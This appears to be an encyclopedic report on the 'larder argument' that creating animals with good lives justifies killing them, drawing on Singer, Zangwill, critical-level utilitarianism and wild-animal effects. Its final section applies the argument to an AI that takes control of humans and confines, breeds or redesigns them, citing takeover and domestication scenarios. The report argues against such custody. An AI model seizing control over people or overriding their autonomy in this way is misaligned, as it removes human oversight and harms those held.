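Heikkinen suspects that the diner's defence appeals to us partly because it lets us blame farmers for whatever troubles us about meat. To test this, he imagines a future in which farming animals is illegal and machines produce meat to order. A customer clicks a button, and a 3D printer makes a fertilised egg without using any existing chicken. The bird grows very fast and has health problems, but its life is barely worth living. After a few weeks its genes cause its heart to stop, and robots process the meat and deliver it. Nobody could have given that particular bird a better life.

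The diner's defence is that nobody harms the chicken in a way it could complain about. Heikkinen expects readers to be troubled anyway, and concludes that farmers were hiding a weakness in the argument.

The example changes too much to establish that. Someone designed a bird to be ill, and presumably could have designed a healthier one, so our unease may come from the non-identity problem. Nobody slaughters McMahan's genetically short-lived animals either, and he found it hard to object to them. The customer's relation to the bird also differs, because clicking the button creates a particular chicken for the customer to eat, while buying a supermarket chicken that is already dead only makes a farmer more likely to breed another.

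Heikkinen accepts that some readers will not share his reaction. His last example is harder to dismiss because it uses children.

### Children bred for their kidneys

Heikkinen imagines that we learn to breed large numbers of children whose kidneys can save other people's lives. Imperfections in the technology give the children painful diseases, and they all die of natural causes at seven. Until then they live in something like a kindergarten, where the staff treat them as well as possible. Their lives are worth living, and they would not exist without the demand for kidneys. The diner's defence implies that the children have no complaint against the patients for harming them, and because nobody could treat them better, they have none against the staff either.

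In *Why the diner is not defended*, a student thesis at Nanyang Technological University, Branson (2023) argues that Podgorski's supporters must either accept farming humans for food or organs, or return to the dispute about the moral status of animals.

Heikkinen adds that if such farms were cheap to run, we might be obliged to build them. Podgorski's 2021 theory, as Thornley describes it, seems to imply this if we consider only complaints. Suppose a patient's life will be worth 80 with a kidney and 20 without one, and a farmed child's life will be worth 10. The patient has a complaint of 60 against not building the farm, and nobody has a complaint against building it. If those are the only two options, the theory requires us to build the farm.

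Almost everyone will reject that conclusion, but many people also share Podgorski's view that you may buy the chocolate bar. Heikkinen would rather give up the view about the chocolate. He suggests that we excuse the purchase because it seems too demanding to give up ordinary pleasures for the sake of remote effects on future people. But Podgorski's second version of the story requires the same sacrifice, and in that version we readily agree that you must not buy the bar. The sacrifice may still influence our judgment when the objection to buying is weaker, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

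We could instead keep both judgements by appealing to Kavka's idea that it is wrong to create people merely as a means. You buy the chocolate because you want chocolate, and Theodore's birth is a side effect that does nothing for you. The kidney farm creates children for their organs. Heikkinen allows that this may be the relevant difference, but argues that it would then also count heavily against eating meat. If creating someone merely as a means is what makes the kidney farm monstrous, and pigs have equal status, Podgorski can't treat this as one of the weaker objections he set aside.

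This is persuasive about farmers, and about anyone who has an animal bred so they can eat it, but less so about supermarket shoppers. The farmer bred the pig whose meat is on the shelf as a means, but the shopper had no part in that decision, and somebody else will probably eat the next pig. The shopper foresees the next pig's birth much as the chocolate buyer foresees Theodore's.

A patient who accepts a stored kidney is in a similar position. The child it came from is already dead, and the patient only foresees that the farm will breed a replacement. We might excuse someone who would otherwise die, but we would surely condemn someone who bought the kidney to fry for dinner. That buyer doesn't intend for anyone to be created, so intention alone cannot explain why the purchase is wrong. The better explanation is that the buyer benefits from a practice that treats children as stock, and helps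 to keep it going. If pigs have the same status as children, people who buy pork do the same.

A defender could say that people must never be used merely as a means but that pigs may be, as long as nobody makes the pigs worse off. On this view, buying the chocolate and the pork would be permissible, but the kidney farm would still be wrong. The defender would then have to explain why pigs have a lower status than people, and what that implies for humans whose mental abilities are no greater than a pig's.

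## Is there a duty to breed and eat more animals with good lives?

Some defenders of the larder argument say that people ought to buy meat from animals that live well, which is a stronger claim than that buying it wrongs no animal. In 2002 the American economist Robin Hanson wrote that such meat is moral and "veggies are immoral", because buying meat creates animals with worthwhile lives and buying asparagus does not.

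John and Sebo (2020), in *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals*, quote Hanson and distinguish a weak version of the argument from a strong one. The weak version's premise is only that adding animals with good lives does not make the world worse, and its conclusion is that we may eat them. The strong version requires the premise that adding them makes the world better. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by their sum of welfare, breeding our pig with a life of +15 improves the world by 15. If we ought to do whatever makes the world best, and nothing else changes, we ought to breed the pig. Since farmers breed pigs only if somebody buys pork, somebody ought to buy it.

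### Peter Singer's changes of view

In *Animal Liberation* (1975) Singer agreed with Salt that it is nonsense to talk of benefiting a being that does not exist. By the first edition of *Practical Ethics* (1979) he had changed his mind, largely because of Parfit. The third edition (extract reprinted by the National Humanities Center) uses one of Parfit's examples to explain why.

Two women each risk having a child with the same disability. One is already pregnant and can prevent it by taking a pill. The other, like Wilma, can prevent it only by waiting three months and having a different child. If neither does, they seem to have acted equally wrongly, but only the pregnant woman's child would have been better off had its mother acted differently. Višak's theory counts only those who will exist whatever we decide, so it implies that the other woman did nothing wrong. Singer concluded that we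 must give some weight to lives that might never begin. A defender of meat can then argue that the next pig's happiness also counts, and may make up for what the slaughtered pig loses.

Singer did not want to say the same about people. He distinguished beings that are aware of themselves as existing over time, and want to go on living, from beings that are conscious only from moment to moment. He argued that if a farmer painlessly kills an animal of the second kind in its sleep and replaces it with another, the change is much like one animal falling asleep and waking up, because the dead animal had no plans or hopes for the next day. A self-aware being does have such desires, and another being's happiness does not satisfy them.

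The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that a utilitarian who lets new pleasures replace lost ones should also let new desires replace thwarted ones. Singer answered that satisfying a desire somebody already has is different from creating a desire in order to satisfy it. Even when we have plenty of water to give thirsty people, we do not make more people thirsty so that they can drink it. He suggested treating each new desire as a debit in a moral ledger, so that satisfying the desire merely cancels the debit.

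On the ledger view, even the happiest life ends slightly in debit because nobody satisfies every desire, so it would have been better if none of us had been born. Singer avoided this conclusion by adding that some kinds of life have a value that does not depend on anyone's desires. He thought a universe of people leading rich lives, or one containing only happy sheep, was obviously better than one with no conscious beings. He admitted that this left him with two kinds of value and no clear way to weigh one against the other.

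It is also unclear which animals Singer should count as replaceable. One philosopher commenting on the extract argues that a cow walking towards better grass wants something she must stay alive to get. If so, killing her on the way thwarts a desire, though a more modest one than a wish to finish a degree. Another commenter, Leslie Francis, argues that debits can't do everything Singer needs them to, because a utilitarian must allow enough satisfaction elsewhere to outweigh them.

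Singer changed his view again in 2014, when he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended a utilitarianism based on pleasure and pain instead of desires. This view drops the ledger of desires that had protected self-aware beings from being treated as replaceable. A utilitarian of this kind can still object to killing people because it terrifies and grieves others, but can't claim that a new person's happiness could never make up for the happiness the victim loses.

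### Hare, Crisp and the clones

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who had taught Singer, accepted the total view and was less troubled by its consequences. In his 1993 essay on why he was "only a demi-vegetarian", he said that he ate little meat and was careful about where it came from. He thought a short, happy life was better for an animal than no life, so he saw no objection in principle to rearing animals well and killing them painlessly.

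Roger Crisp, another Oxford philosopher, had already drawn the stronger conclusion in 1988. He argued that a utilitarian must refuse meat from intensive farms, which includes most supermarket meat, because the animals there suffer too much. He also argued that a utilitarian must eat meat from some animals reared less intensively, because the practice gives them worthwhile lives and gives people pleasure.

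Singer tests this reasoning with an example about people. Suppose parents can have each newborn child cloned, to supply the child with organs later in life. Technicians alter the clones as embryos so that their minds never develop beyond an infant's. Carers bring them up apart from other people, and they live like happy, well-kept babies until a surgeon painlessly kills them. The organ sales pay for the next generation of clones. In Singer's story, Buddhists refuse to take part. A modern Leslie Stephen could tell them that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for organs than the clone, and that if all the world were Buddhist there would be no clones.

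The clones understand no more about their future than many farm animals do, so Singer thinks it is hard to accept the argument for pigs and reject it for clones without favouring humans simply for being human. These particular clones may never have had the potential to develop further, for the same reason that a fast-growing chicken could never have grown slowly, which weakens the objection that the technicians deprived them of that potential by deliberately stopping their development. Pluhar reviews several attempts to free utilitarianism from such results in *Utilitarian killing, replacement, and rights* (1990) and concludes that none succeeds. She thinks people who cannot accept the results need a different moral theory.

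### More pigs or better pigs?

The total view can rank a larger flock of lamer chickens above a smaller, healthier one, and it can do the same when the difference in welfare is much greater. Suppose a region could support either 1,000 pigs with excellent lives of +40 each or 50,000 pigs with lives of +1 each. The totals are 40,000 and 50,000, so the total view ranks the second herd higher. Parfit called the human version of this result the repugnant conclusion. For any population of people with wonderful lives, the total view ranks some much larger population higher, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living.

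This means that an argument for keeping contented animals on pasture can end up recommending crowded sheds, as long as conditions stay just good enough. It also gives no reason to prefer pigs to other animals. Singer points out that if more happy lives are always better, we should replace most human beings with mice or other small animals, since the planet could support far more of them. If a defender answers that happy people are worth more than happy mice, Salt's reply to Thompson counts against the case for meat, because growing crops for people supports more people than raising animals does.

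Supporters of the total view reply that people who imagine a life of +1 may picture misery, although such a life by definition contains more good than bad. They add that we are poor at imagining large numbers, so our feelings about 50,000 small benefits may be a bad guide to their combined value. Finally, they argue that the alternatives also have strange results.

One alternative is to say that a life must do better than break even before adding it improves the world. For any group of animals, the value they add is

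V = Σ(wᵢ − c)

where wᵢ is the lifetime welfare of each animal, c is the level a life must exceed to count as an improvement, and Σ means that we add up the results for all the animals. If c is zero, this is the total view. If c is higher, it is critical-level utilitarianism, which Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Critical-level utilitarianism and the population-ethics dilemma*, discuss in connection with choices that affect how many humans and other animals will live. Broome's account of when an extra life improves the world takes the same form.

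| Animals added | Value if c = 0 | Value if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pigs at +15 | +15,000 | −5,000 |
| 300 pigs at +40 | +12,000 | +6,000 |
| 100 pigs at −20 | −2,000 | −4,000 |

If c is zero, breeding 1,000 pigs like ours makes the world much better, and does more good than breeding 300 pigs with much better lives. If c is 20, breeding the 1,000 makes the world worse, even though each pig's life is good for the pig. Whether there is a duty to eat meat therefore depends on the value of c, which we can't determine by studying pigs.

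A positive c also counts against replacing animals. A farmer could let one pig live out its natural life, for a total of +60, or raise and slaughter four pigs in turn, each with a life of +15. On the total view, these options are equally good. If c is 20, the single long life is worth +40 and the four short ones are worth −20 in total, because c is subtracted once for each pig.

The last row of the table shows a drawback of this view. When c is 20, adding 100 pigs that suffer more than they enjoy is less bad than adding 1,000 pigs with lives worth living. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and many find it harder to accept than the repugnant one. Lowering c reduces the problem for pigs like those in our example but moves the view closer to the repugnant conclusion.

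In *Pigs and Guinea Pigs*, the economists Blackorby and Donaldson (1992) combined a simple model of meat production with ethical rules that count both how many animals there are and how well each one lives. They found that even when using animals for food is morally acceptable, an unregulated market produces more of them than it should. If customers pay for meat and not for the animals' comfort, a farmer gains by fitting in another pig and loses by giving the existing ones more room. Blackorby and Donaldson concluded that farm animals need "bills of rights" that the market cannot override.

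Romain Espinosa and Nicolas Treich extended the model in 2021 by varying how much weight society gives to animals' welfare. They showed that more weight increases the best level of meat consumption if farmed animals have lives worth living, and reduces it if they don't. In their survey, experts on farm animals and people who often ate meat were more likely than others to think those lives were worth living. This may be because the experts know more about the animals and the meat eaters want to justify eating them.

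### If happy pigs, why not happy children?

Most people believe that it is wrong to have a child who will live in agony, but that nobody has a duty to have a child just because the child would be happy. This pair of beliefs is called the procreation asymmetry. If it is true and also applies to animals, a person who refuses to pay for another contented pig violates no duty. Breeding the pig may still be permissible, because the weak version of the argument does not rely on the claim that happy lives make the world better.

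Defenders of the total view reply that it need not require everyone to have children. They say we have a reason to create happy people, but other reasons usually outweigh it. Pregnancy and parenthood are heavy burdens, and parents who don't want a child may raise it badly. They also ask why a child's future misery should count against conceiving it if its future happiness doesn't count in favor. McMahan's distinction offers one answer, since it lets happiness offset the suffering in a life without giving us a reason to start that life. But the distinction still needs an explanation, even if it gives the right results.

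Singer's ledger explains why we have a reason not to create a miserable child but no reason to create a happy one. A miserable child has many desires that nobody will satisfy, so creating it leaves a debit, while a contented child's desires mostly cancel out. But even a contented child always has some unsatisfied desires, which leave a small debit, so by the ledger we should not create it either unless its life has value of some other kind. Once Singer adds that other kind of value, he again has a reason to create happy children and happy sheep.

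The appeal to costs in defence of the total view also weakens the duty to eat meat. If the burdens of parenthood can outweigh the happiness of a whole human life, then people who dislike meat, or believe that killing animals is wrong, can also object that eating it would be a burden to them. Their burden is smaller than that of bringing up a child, but one shopper also has only a small effect on the number of pigs.

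### Zangwill's argument from history

The British philosopher Nick Zangwill argued in 2021 for a duty to eat meat on different grounds. He says that people and domesticated animals have benefited each other for thousands of years, and that this history obliges us to continue. He compares this to friendship, or to the duty of grown children to look after parents who once looked after them. If we found creatures on Mars that would benefit from our eating them, he thinks eating them would be kind but not a duty, because we have no history with them.

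Zangwill bases the duty on the past, so he does not have to say that more lives are always better. He says we are not required to maximise the number of sheep, and so he avoids the repugnant conclusion. The duty covers only animals with good lives, which he thinks account for at least 5 per cent of meat production. His favourite example is New Zealand's outdoor sheep. The duty does not extend to wild animals. Because each kind of animal has its own history with us, a practice that has benefited chickens gives us no reason to eat ducks. Other duties can also outweigh this one.

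McMahan argued that how an animal came to exist is irrelevant once it is alive and somebody is about to kill it. Zangwill disagrees. He imagines a farm animal that miraculously gains speech for an hour and protests against its slaughter. He would tell the animal that it is a selfish free rider, like somebody who avoids paying taxes, because it has benefited from a practice that cannot continue if every animal escapes. He describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each individual gains by refusing to cooperate but everybody loses if they all refuse.

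That description does not fit, because if all the sheep now alive escaped slaughter and had somebody to look after them, every one would gain. The only losers would be sheep that farmers never bred, and they are not taking part in anything. The talking animal also did not accept a benefit on agreed terms. Zangwill says that slaughter is when it is time for the sheep "to pay", which is the bargain Salt's pig said it had never made.

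The comparisons with friends and parents have a similar problem. A history of mutual help is a good reason to keep helping a friend, but killing a sheep does not help that sheep. Zangwill accepts this, and concedes that we do not usually eat our friends or parents. He thinks the difference does not matter because caring for sheep as a kind involves killing them. But a farmer who owed a particular ewe something for her wool and lambs would more naturally repay her by letting her grow old.

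### The replies to Zangwill

Zangwill's article drew replies within a year, including Kreutz's, which uses the example of puppies bred for the furnace. David Benatar also replied in 2022. Zangwill had criticised Benatar's asymmetry between pain and pleasure, remarking that the number 7 also lacks pain and there is nothing good about that.

Kappes (2022), in *Feeding Trolls*, complains that Zangwill claims more than he argues for. Zangwill argues that people collectively have some duty, which other considerations can override, to eat meat from animals with good lives. Yet he also writes that not eating meat is wrong and that vegans are "selfish free riders". Kappes points out that even if there were such a collective duty, it would not require everybody to take part, so a vegan who eats no lamb does nothing wrong if other people eat enough to keep New Zealand's flocks going.

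Kappes also asks what counts as the practice that has benefited animals. If it is meat eating in general, it includes factory farming, and since Zangwill accepts that most factory-farmed animals may live badly, a parallel argument from harm would give us a duty to end it. If it is only keeping animals that live well, it is not clear why it has to include slaughter. People could continue a long and mutually beneficial relationship with sheep by keeping them for wool, or with pigs by keeping them as companions. Zangwill anticipates this objection and replies that only demand for meat will support large numbers of animals. That is probably true at present, but the duty he defends is not supposed to be about keeping animals in large numbers.

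The most recent reply comes from the Barcelona philosopher Adrián Solís-Peña. Solís-Peña (2026), in *Comer carne no es un deber moral*, takes Zangwill to be relying on the principle that if a practice significantly benefits both the person who keeps it up and somebody else, that person has a duty to continue. He gives three counterexamples:

- Marc cannot afford a gym, so he goes running with his friend Mar's dog, which Mar has no time to walk. When Marc gets a better job and joins a gym, he may stop.
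- Bullfighting provides work for people, and fighting bulls live pleasantly on ranches until the day people torture them to death. Defenders say the breed would disappear without it.
- People smugglers make money, and some of their victims escape a war in which they might have died.

The dog example counts against a duty but not against a permission, since nobody thinks Marc was wrong to walk the dog. Solís-Peña thinks the other two examples defeat even the weaker claim that mutual benefit makes a practice permissible. Smuggling is the easiest case for Zangwill to answer, because he holds that people have rights which animals lack, but bullfighting is much harder. A fighting bull typically spends several years on open pasture, longer than most beef cattle live, and its breeders have a long history with its ancestors. If its good life does not make the bullring acceptable, the history of sheep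 farming cannot by itself make slaughtering sheep acceptable. Zangwill could say that the torture is unnecessary, but bullfighting requires it, and the defenders of bullfighting say the bulls would not exist otherwise.

### The wild animals that farmland displaces

Growing a pig's feed takes land where wild animals might have lived, but the total view's case for meat has so far assumed that breeding a pig adds a life and removes none. In a 2005 paper subtitled "The Illogic of the Larder", Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan asked whether farming adds more years of animal life than it takes away. For the sake of argument, they assumed that all farmed and wild animals have lives worth living, and they counted a year of life equally for every animal.

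Matheny and Chan drew on evidence that fewer birds live on cropland than in forests. According to Reducing Suffering, a website about wild animals, they estimated that an extra hectare of crops prevents 30 years of life among wild mammals and birds. According to Utilitarian Essays, a related site, they found that raising cattle or pigs prevents more years of wild animal life than it adds on the farm, while raising chickens does the opposite.

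A rough calculation shows why chickens come out differently. It treats the figure of 30 as a yearly one.

| | Cropland needed for a year | Wild life prevented | The farmed animal's own life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat chicken | 3 square metres | 3 days | 48 days |
| Pig | 280 square metres | 10 months | 6 months |

The estimate of the land needed to feed a chicken comes from Utilitarian Essays. The estimate for a pig is based on the assumption that it eats about 300 kilograms of feed, grown at the maize yield used in the same essay. Growing a pig's feed displaces more life than the pig itself has, whereas a chicken needs only a little feed to live for several weeks.

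Matheny and Chan's figures weaken the case for a duty to eat meat. Beef cattle are the farmed animals most likely to have good lives, but on these figures producing more beef reduces the total amount of animal life. Chicken is the product that increases it, and the typical meat chicken is among the animals least likely to have a life worth living.

The result for chickens also depends on leaving out reptiles, amphibians and fish. Matheny and Chan thought counting all vertebrates could raise the number of displaced animals by orders of magnitude. In the table above, the chicken's advantage disappears if the figure for wild animals is about 15 times higher.

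Other assumptions could push the answer the other way. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2013) cites figures showing that temperate forest produces about 1,250 grams of carbon in plant matter per square metre each year and cropland about 650, so turning forest into fields leaves less for wild animals to eat. But fields do not always replace forest. Reducing Suffering cites research that found farmland in the American Midwest to be as productive as temperate forest and about twice as productive as natural prairie. People and livestock eat the crop, so a productive field may still hold few birds, but the loss is likely to be smaller where the land would otherwise be grassland.

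The answer also depends on whether a year of a mouse's life should count as much as a year of a cow's. A cow's brain weighs over 400 grams, a chicken's a few grams and a frog's much less than one. Reflective Disequilibrium explains that if we weight animals by the size of their nervous systems and leave out small invertebrates, farm animals outweigh wild ones, which reverses the conclusion that farming reduces animal life.

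### What if most wild lives are bad?

Matheny and Chan assumed that wild animals have lives worth living. But many species produce huge numbers of young, most of which starve or get eaten soon after birth, so some writers conclude that suffering outweighs happiness in nature. If they are right, beef's displacement of wild animals counts in its favour. Reflective Disequilibrium points out that this is uncomfortable for campaigners who hold this view and also promote veganism as a proven way to reduce suffering, because vegan diets might leave more land for wild animals whose lives are bad.

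If we assume for simplicity that a day in the wild and a day on a farm are equally bad, the figures in the table imply that raising a pig reduces the total amount of bad life, because it adds six months and prevents ten. Raising a chicken increases the total, because it adds 48 days and prevents three. Utilitarian Essays draws the same conclusion about chickens and ranks beef as the least harmful kind of meat. This is no longer a larder argument, because it favours beef for reducing the number of wild animals rather than for giving cattle good lives.

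The bleak view is uncertain. Reflective Disequilibrium is agnostic about it, and notes that even an animal with a short life is not dying for most of it. The animals that die youngest also tend to have the simplest nervous systems, so they may feel less.

Farming's effects on insects could outweigh all the effects counted so far. Utilitarian Essays estimates that the land which feeds one chicken supports about 3,000 insects for a year. If farming changed that number by 5 per cent, each chicken would add or remove 150 years of insect life, and the essay does not claim to know which. It gives a rough guess that the suffering of 100 to 1,000 insects matters about as much as that of one chicken, so the unknown effect on insects is roughly as important as the known effect on the chicken. Someone who thinks that insects feel nothing can ignore this, but anyone who gives them even a small weight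 cannot say with much confidence whether a meal increases or reduces total welfare.

### Other uses for the land and money

Even if buying good beef improves the world, that doesn't mean we ought to buy it. On the total view, we ought to do the most good we can, and Matheny and Chan's last objection is that the resources used to produce meat could bring many more animals into existence if people used them differently. According to Our World in Data, a world that ate only plants would need about 1 billion hectares of farmland instead of 4 billion. The other 3 billion could become forest or grassland, feed a larger human population, or support animals that nobody slaughters.

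Someone who pays extra for pasture-raised beef in order to create good lives could instead buy beans and give the difference to a sanctuary, or to a campaign that gets hens out of cages. The campaign creates no new animals, but if it raises the welfare of 1,000 hens from −10 to +5, it adds 15,000 to the total, as much as breeding 1,000 of our example pigs. Crisp's duty holds only if buying meat does more good than every other use of the money, not just more than buying asparagus. The duty is more plausible for people who would otherwise spend the money on something that helps nobody, but then it arises because they are unwilling to do better.

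John and Sebo add a utilitarian reason for caution. They think the total view is right about which acts are right, but that people who try to calculate the best outcome case by case will often get it wrong, through bias or lack of information. Bias is especially likely when people calculate that they should eat what they already enjoy eating. For most decisions, John and Sebo recommend following rules that include respect for rights and relationships of care. Hare had also argued that everyday life needs such rules, but he thought the rules allowed eating well-kept animals, whereas John and Sebo think they strengthen the case for abolishing animal farming.

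## Could an AI that created or sustained humans defend harsh custody by their existence?

Philosophers have applied the larder argument to artificial intelligence, though usually with people in the farmer's place and a machine in the pig's. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that machines that could reason as people do and had a human-like capacity for joy and suffering would deserve much the same moral consideration as people. They also answer what they call the objection from existential debt, which holds that such a machine would owe its makers its life, so the makers could end or control that life as they pleased, provided it had been worth living.

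Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. The robot protests that it deserves to go on existing as much as the owner does, and the owner replies that it should be thankful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the robot with a steer that grazes happily on lush hills and would never have lived if the rancher had not planned to kill it. They are unsure whether the owner's defence works for the steer, but they reject it for the robot, which they think is more like a child.

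For comparison, Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a couple, Ana and Vijay, who give their son eight happy years and then decide they would rather buy a boat. Nobody else can easily take him, so they kill him painlessly. They say they would not have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that the boy in some sense owes his parents his existence, but deny that this is "a callable debt". They think makers owe more to the beings they make than to strangers, because they are responsible for those beings' existence and often for their character. Someone who ran a simulated world with conscious inhabitants would be a god to them, and would probably have a god's duty to see that they did not suffer needlessly.

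Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Hedonic Offsetting for Harms to Artificial Intelligence?*, later considered a stronger version of the defence, in which the benefit and the harm are inseparable. If you can save a man's life only by giving him chest compressions that crack his ribs, you do not wrong him by cracking them. Schwitzgebel doubts that humane farming fits this description, because the farmer could spare the pig when it is due for slaughter. An owner who deletes a conscious machine to save $15 a month could also spare it. But he allows that if we had given a machine immense and almost constant joy, we might reasonably insist on a moderately unpleasant favour in return.

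Neither work discusses an AI that makes people, so applying their arguments to one is an inference. The inference is fairly small, because Schwitzgebel and Garza had to argue that a robot could have the moral status of a person, and nobody has to argue this about humans. Killing Ana and Vijay's son would be no more acceptable if machines had made him. It matters more whether the AI can recognise moral reasons and act on them, because otherwise it could harm its captives but not wrong them. The four cases below assume that it can.

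### Published views on AI keepers

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people at almost every mental task, is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone than to keep us as pets, because it would consume the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own. They say this in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

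Yudkowsky and Soares discuss human survival in another part of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, where they give examples of how caring about humans could go wrong. They don't offer these as predictions. An AI with a drive like a conservationist's might preserve humanity but edit it to suit its own tastes, much as people might rid nature of agonising parasites. It might keep people apart to stop them killing each other, or hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might digitise their brains and leave them in a simulation where the first person to master the environment became a permanent dictator.

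Critics doubt that an AI would want to rule us. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the desire to dominate comes from natural selection, in which organisms compete for resources, whereas developers select AI for usefulness. It suggests that AI is more likely to flatter people than enslave them. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that slavery is a poor way to extract work from humans, and suggests that a sufficiently advanced AI could keep them happy using negligible resources, perhaps in a "zoo" or a Garden of Eden. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even an AI that enslaved people would have an incentive to leave them enough resources to remain productive. A dairy farmer has the same incentive to feed a cow, so this argument offers limited reassurance.

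Other writers expect people to gradually become dependent on AI. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* describes domestication as far more likely than annihilation. Jones (2026), in *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, compares our possible future with the lives of his two dogs, which are well fed, get daily exercise and do no chores, unlike their wolf ancestors.

The forum post *Are we the Wolves now?* imagines an AI that encourages people with preferred traits to have children together and eventually takes over human reproduction. It suggests that people bred this way might feel only a fraction of the suffering we do, and asks whether that would be bad. Comparing their suffering with ours is misleading, like comparing farmed animals with wild ones, because the bred people would otherwise never have existed.

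### Four kinds of custody

An AI could come to hold people captive in four different ways. The verdicts below are this report's inferences from arguments about animals, children and machines, unless credited to a named author. Each case assumes harsh custody that still leaves the captives with lives worth living.

| What the AI does | What would have happened without it | The best it could do for the same people |
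|---|---|---|
| Confines people who are already alive | They would be free | Leave them free |
| Keeps people alive who would otherwise die | They would be dead | Keep them alive and let them run their own lives |
| Breeds people and keeps them badly | They would never have lived | Keep them well |
| Designs people who need harsh custody | They would never have lived | Nothing better |

The larder argument relies on the middle column, but we must judge the treatment of existing people mainly by the last column.

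### Confining people who are already alive

An AI that locks up people who were alive before it took control cannot say that they owe it their existence, so the larder argument does not apply to them. Nor can it justify locking them up by saying that it could have killed them, just as a burglar who ties up a family does them no favour by not murdering them. In Mund's example, Angry Alastair slaps you instead of stabbing you, when he should do neither. Likewise, the AI should neither kill people nor lock them up.

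Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, discuss the reverse case, in which humans confine an AI. They imagine Emma, a conscious computer emulation of a human brain, whom a company called OpenMind keeps in a secure research centre. She says she would prefer to leave, and the company blocks her attempts to escape. Bradley and Saad think this wrongs her because she is innocent, just as imprisonment wrongs an innocent human. Their argument starts from what we already believe about human prisoners, so it applies directly to humans held by an AI.

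The position seems to change after a generation, because the takeover would affect who was born. Everyone in custody would eventually owe their existence to it, and the AI could truthfully tell them so. However, they would not owe their existence to their current confinement, and the AI could release them without changing the fact that they had been born.

### Keeping people alive who would otherwise die

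Suppose volcanic ash ruins the world's harvests, and an AI keeps several million people alive in sealed shelters. Dying would have been worse for them, so the AI has benefited them whether or not being brought into existence can benefit anyone. In that respect, it has a better claim to have provided a benefit than a farmer who breeds animals.

A sea captain who rescues a drowning sailor has benefited him just as clearly, but may not then keep him below deck for life as an unpaid stoker. The captain could feed him and put him ashore at the next port. If the ship is leaking, the captain may make him help with the pumps, because everyone's survival depends on it. An AI could similarly ration food and forbid people to open the outer doors. But if it also makes them do work unrelated to the shelters by threatening to turn off the air, it is exploiting their need.

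Who caused the dependence also matters. If the AI ruined the harvests, feeding the survivors is the least it owes them, and it can't present that as a gift. Dependence that develops gradually is harder to judge. Jones says wolves became dogs by lingering near campfires for warmth and scraps, without anyone forcing them. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a scenario in which people become "happy slaves" who let an AI decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, because making decisions is tiring.

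People who gave up farming, medicine and engineering in this way would be partly responsible for needing help. That would not make them the AI's property, any more than a sailor who ignored the weather forecast belongs to the captain who rescues him. If the AI encouraged them to forget these skills so that they could never leave, it would bear most of the responsibility. Their children would have had no part in the choice.

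### Breeding people and keeping them badly

An AI might grow people from stored embryos and keep them in bare cells, although it could give them space, company and a say in how they live. It would be like the farmer who keeps a pig at +15 when he could keep it at +40. Being born may have been good for these people, but they would keep that benefit if the AI unlocked the cells. The AI could not defend the confinement by saying it had planned it from the start, just as Nozick's couple could not defend killing their extra child at three by saying they had always planned to. A defender of farming can reply that pigs lack rights, but the AI could not say this about people.

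Ordinary parents all expose their children to some hardship, but they have an excuse that the AI may lack. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, thinks people have a broad right to have children because doing so gives meaning to many human lives, and that there is plausibly no such right to create AIs. Bradley and Saad point out that OpenMind is a company with no welfare, so creating Emma is not an important part of a good life for it. An AI that bred people as workers would probably be in the same position. An AI that had feelings and treated raising children as a central part of its life would have a better claim to create them, but not to keep them in cells.

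An AI might try to tie the benefit to the harm more closely than a farmer can, by rewriting its own program before the first child was born so that it could not treat the children any better. It could then say truthfully that it had no choice about keeping them in cells. But it would have done wrong when it gave up the ability to treat them properly, much as Kavka's couple did when they signed the contract for their slave child. The person who cracks a man's ribs to restart his heart is different, because he did not arrange for this to be the only way of saving him.

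### Designing people who could not live better

The AI could avoid that objection by building the hardship into people's bodies. Suppose it designs people who can breathe only in the sealed halls where it wants them to work and whose hearts stop at forty, then looks after them as well as anyone could. These particular people could not have lived outside the halls or past forty, so they are in the same position as the fast-growing chicken with weak legs.

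On Boonin's view, the AI's defence succeeds as long as the humans' lives are worth living. On most other solutions to the non-identity problem, the AI acted wrongly if it could have designed healthier people instead, and a designer this skilful almost certainly could. If the only alternative was to create nobody, creating these people might be justified on an impersonal view. Kavka's objection to creating people merely as a means would still apply, as it does to the farm where children grow kidneys for other people.

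Bales offers another reason to condemn the AI. Like Woodward, he holds that an act can wrong someone without leaving them worse off. He draws on the philosopher Smolkin's view that we wrong people by creating them with lives that lack some central good they need to flourish, such as autonomy. Bales uses this view to argue against creating machines that want only to serve us. If Smolkin's view is right, it also counts against designing people who can live only in custody, however kind their keeper is.

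Even if the captives' bodies were designed for custody, that wouldn't excuse everything the AI does to them there. They can't go outside because of their lungs, but that doesn't explain why the AI forbids them to choose their own leaders or visit their friends. The "edited" humanity that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would fit this case only if the AI bred new people. If it altered people who were already alive, it could have left them as they were.

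### What captives can say

Boswell asked whether animals would accept existence on the terms they are given. Unlike a pig, a human captive could answer that question once he was old enough to understand it. Being glad to exist is easy to confuse with accepting captivity, but a captive might feel the first without the second. Kavka's slave child doesn't wish he had never been born, but he could still demand his freedom. An AI that asked its captives only whether they were glad to exist would learn something about their welfare but very little about whether they accepted its rule.

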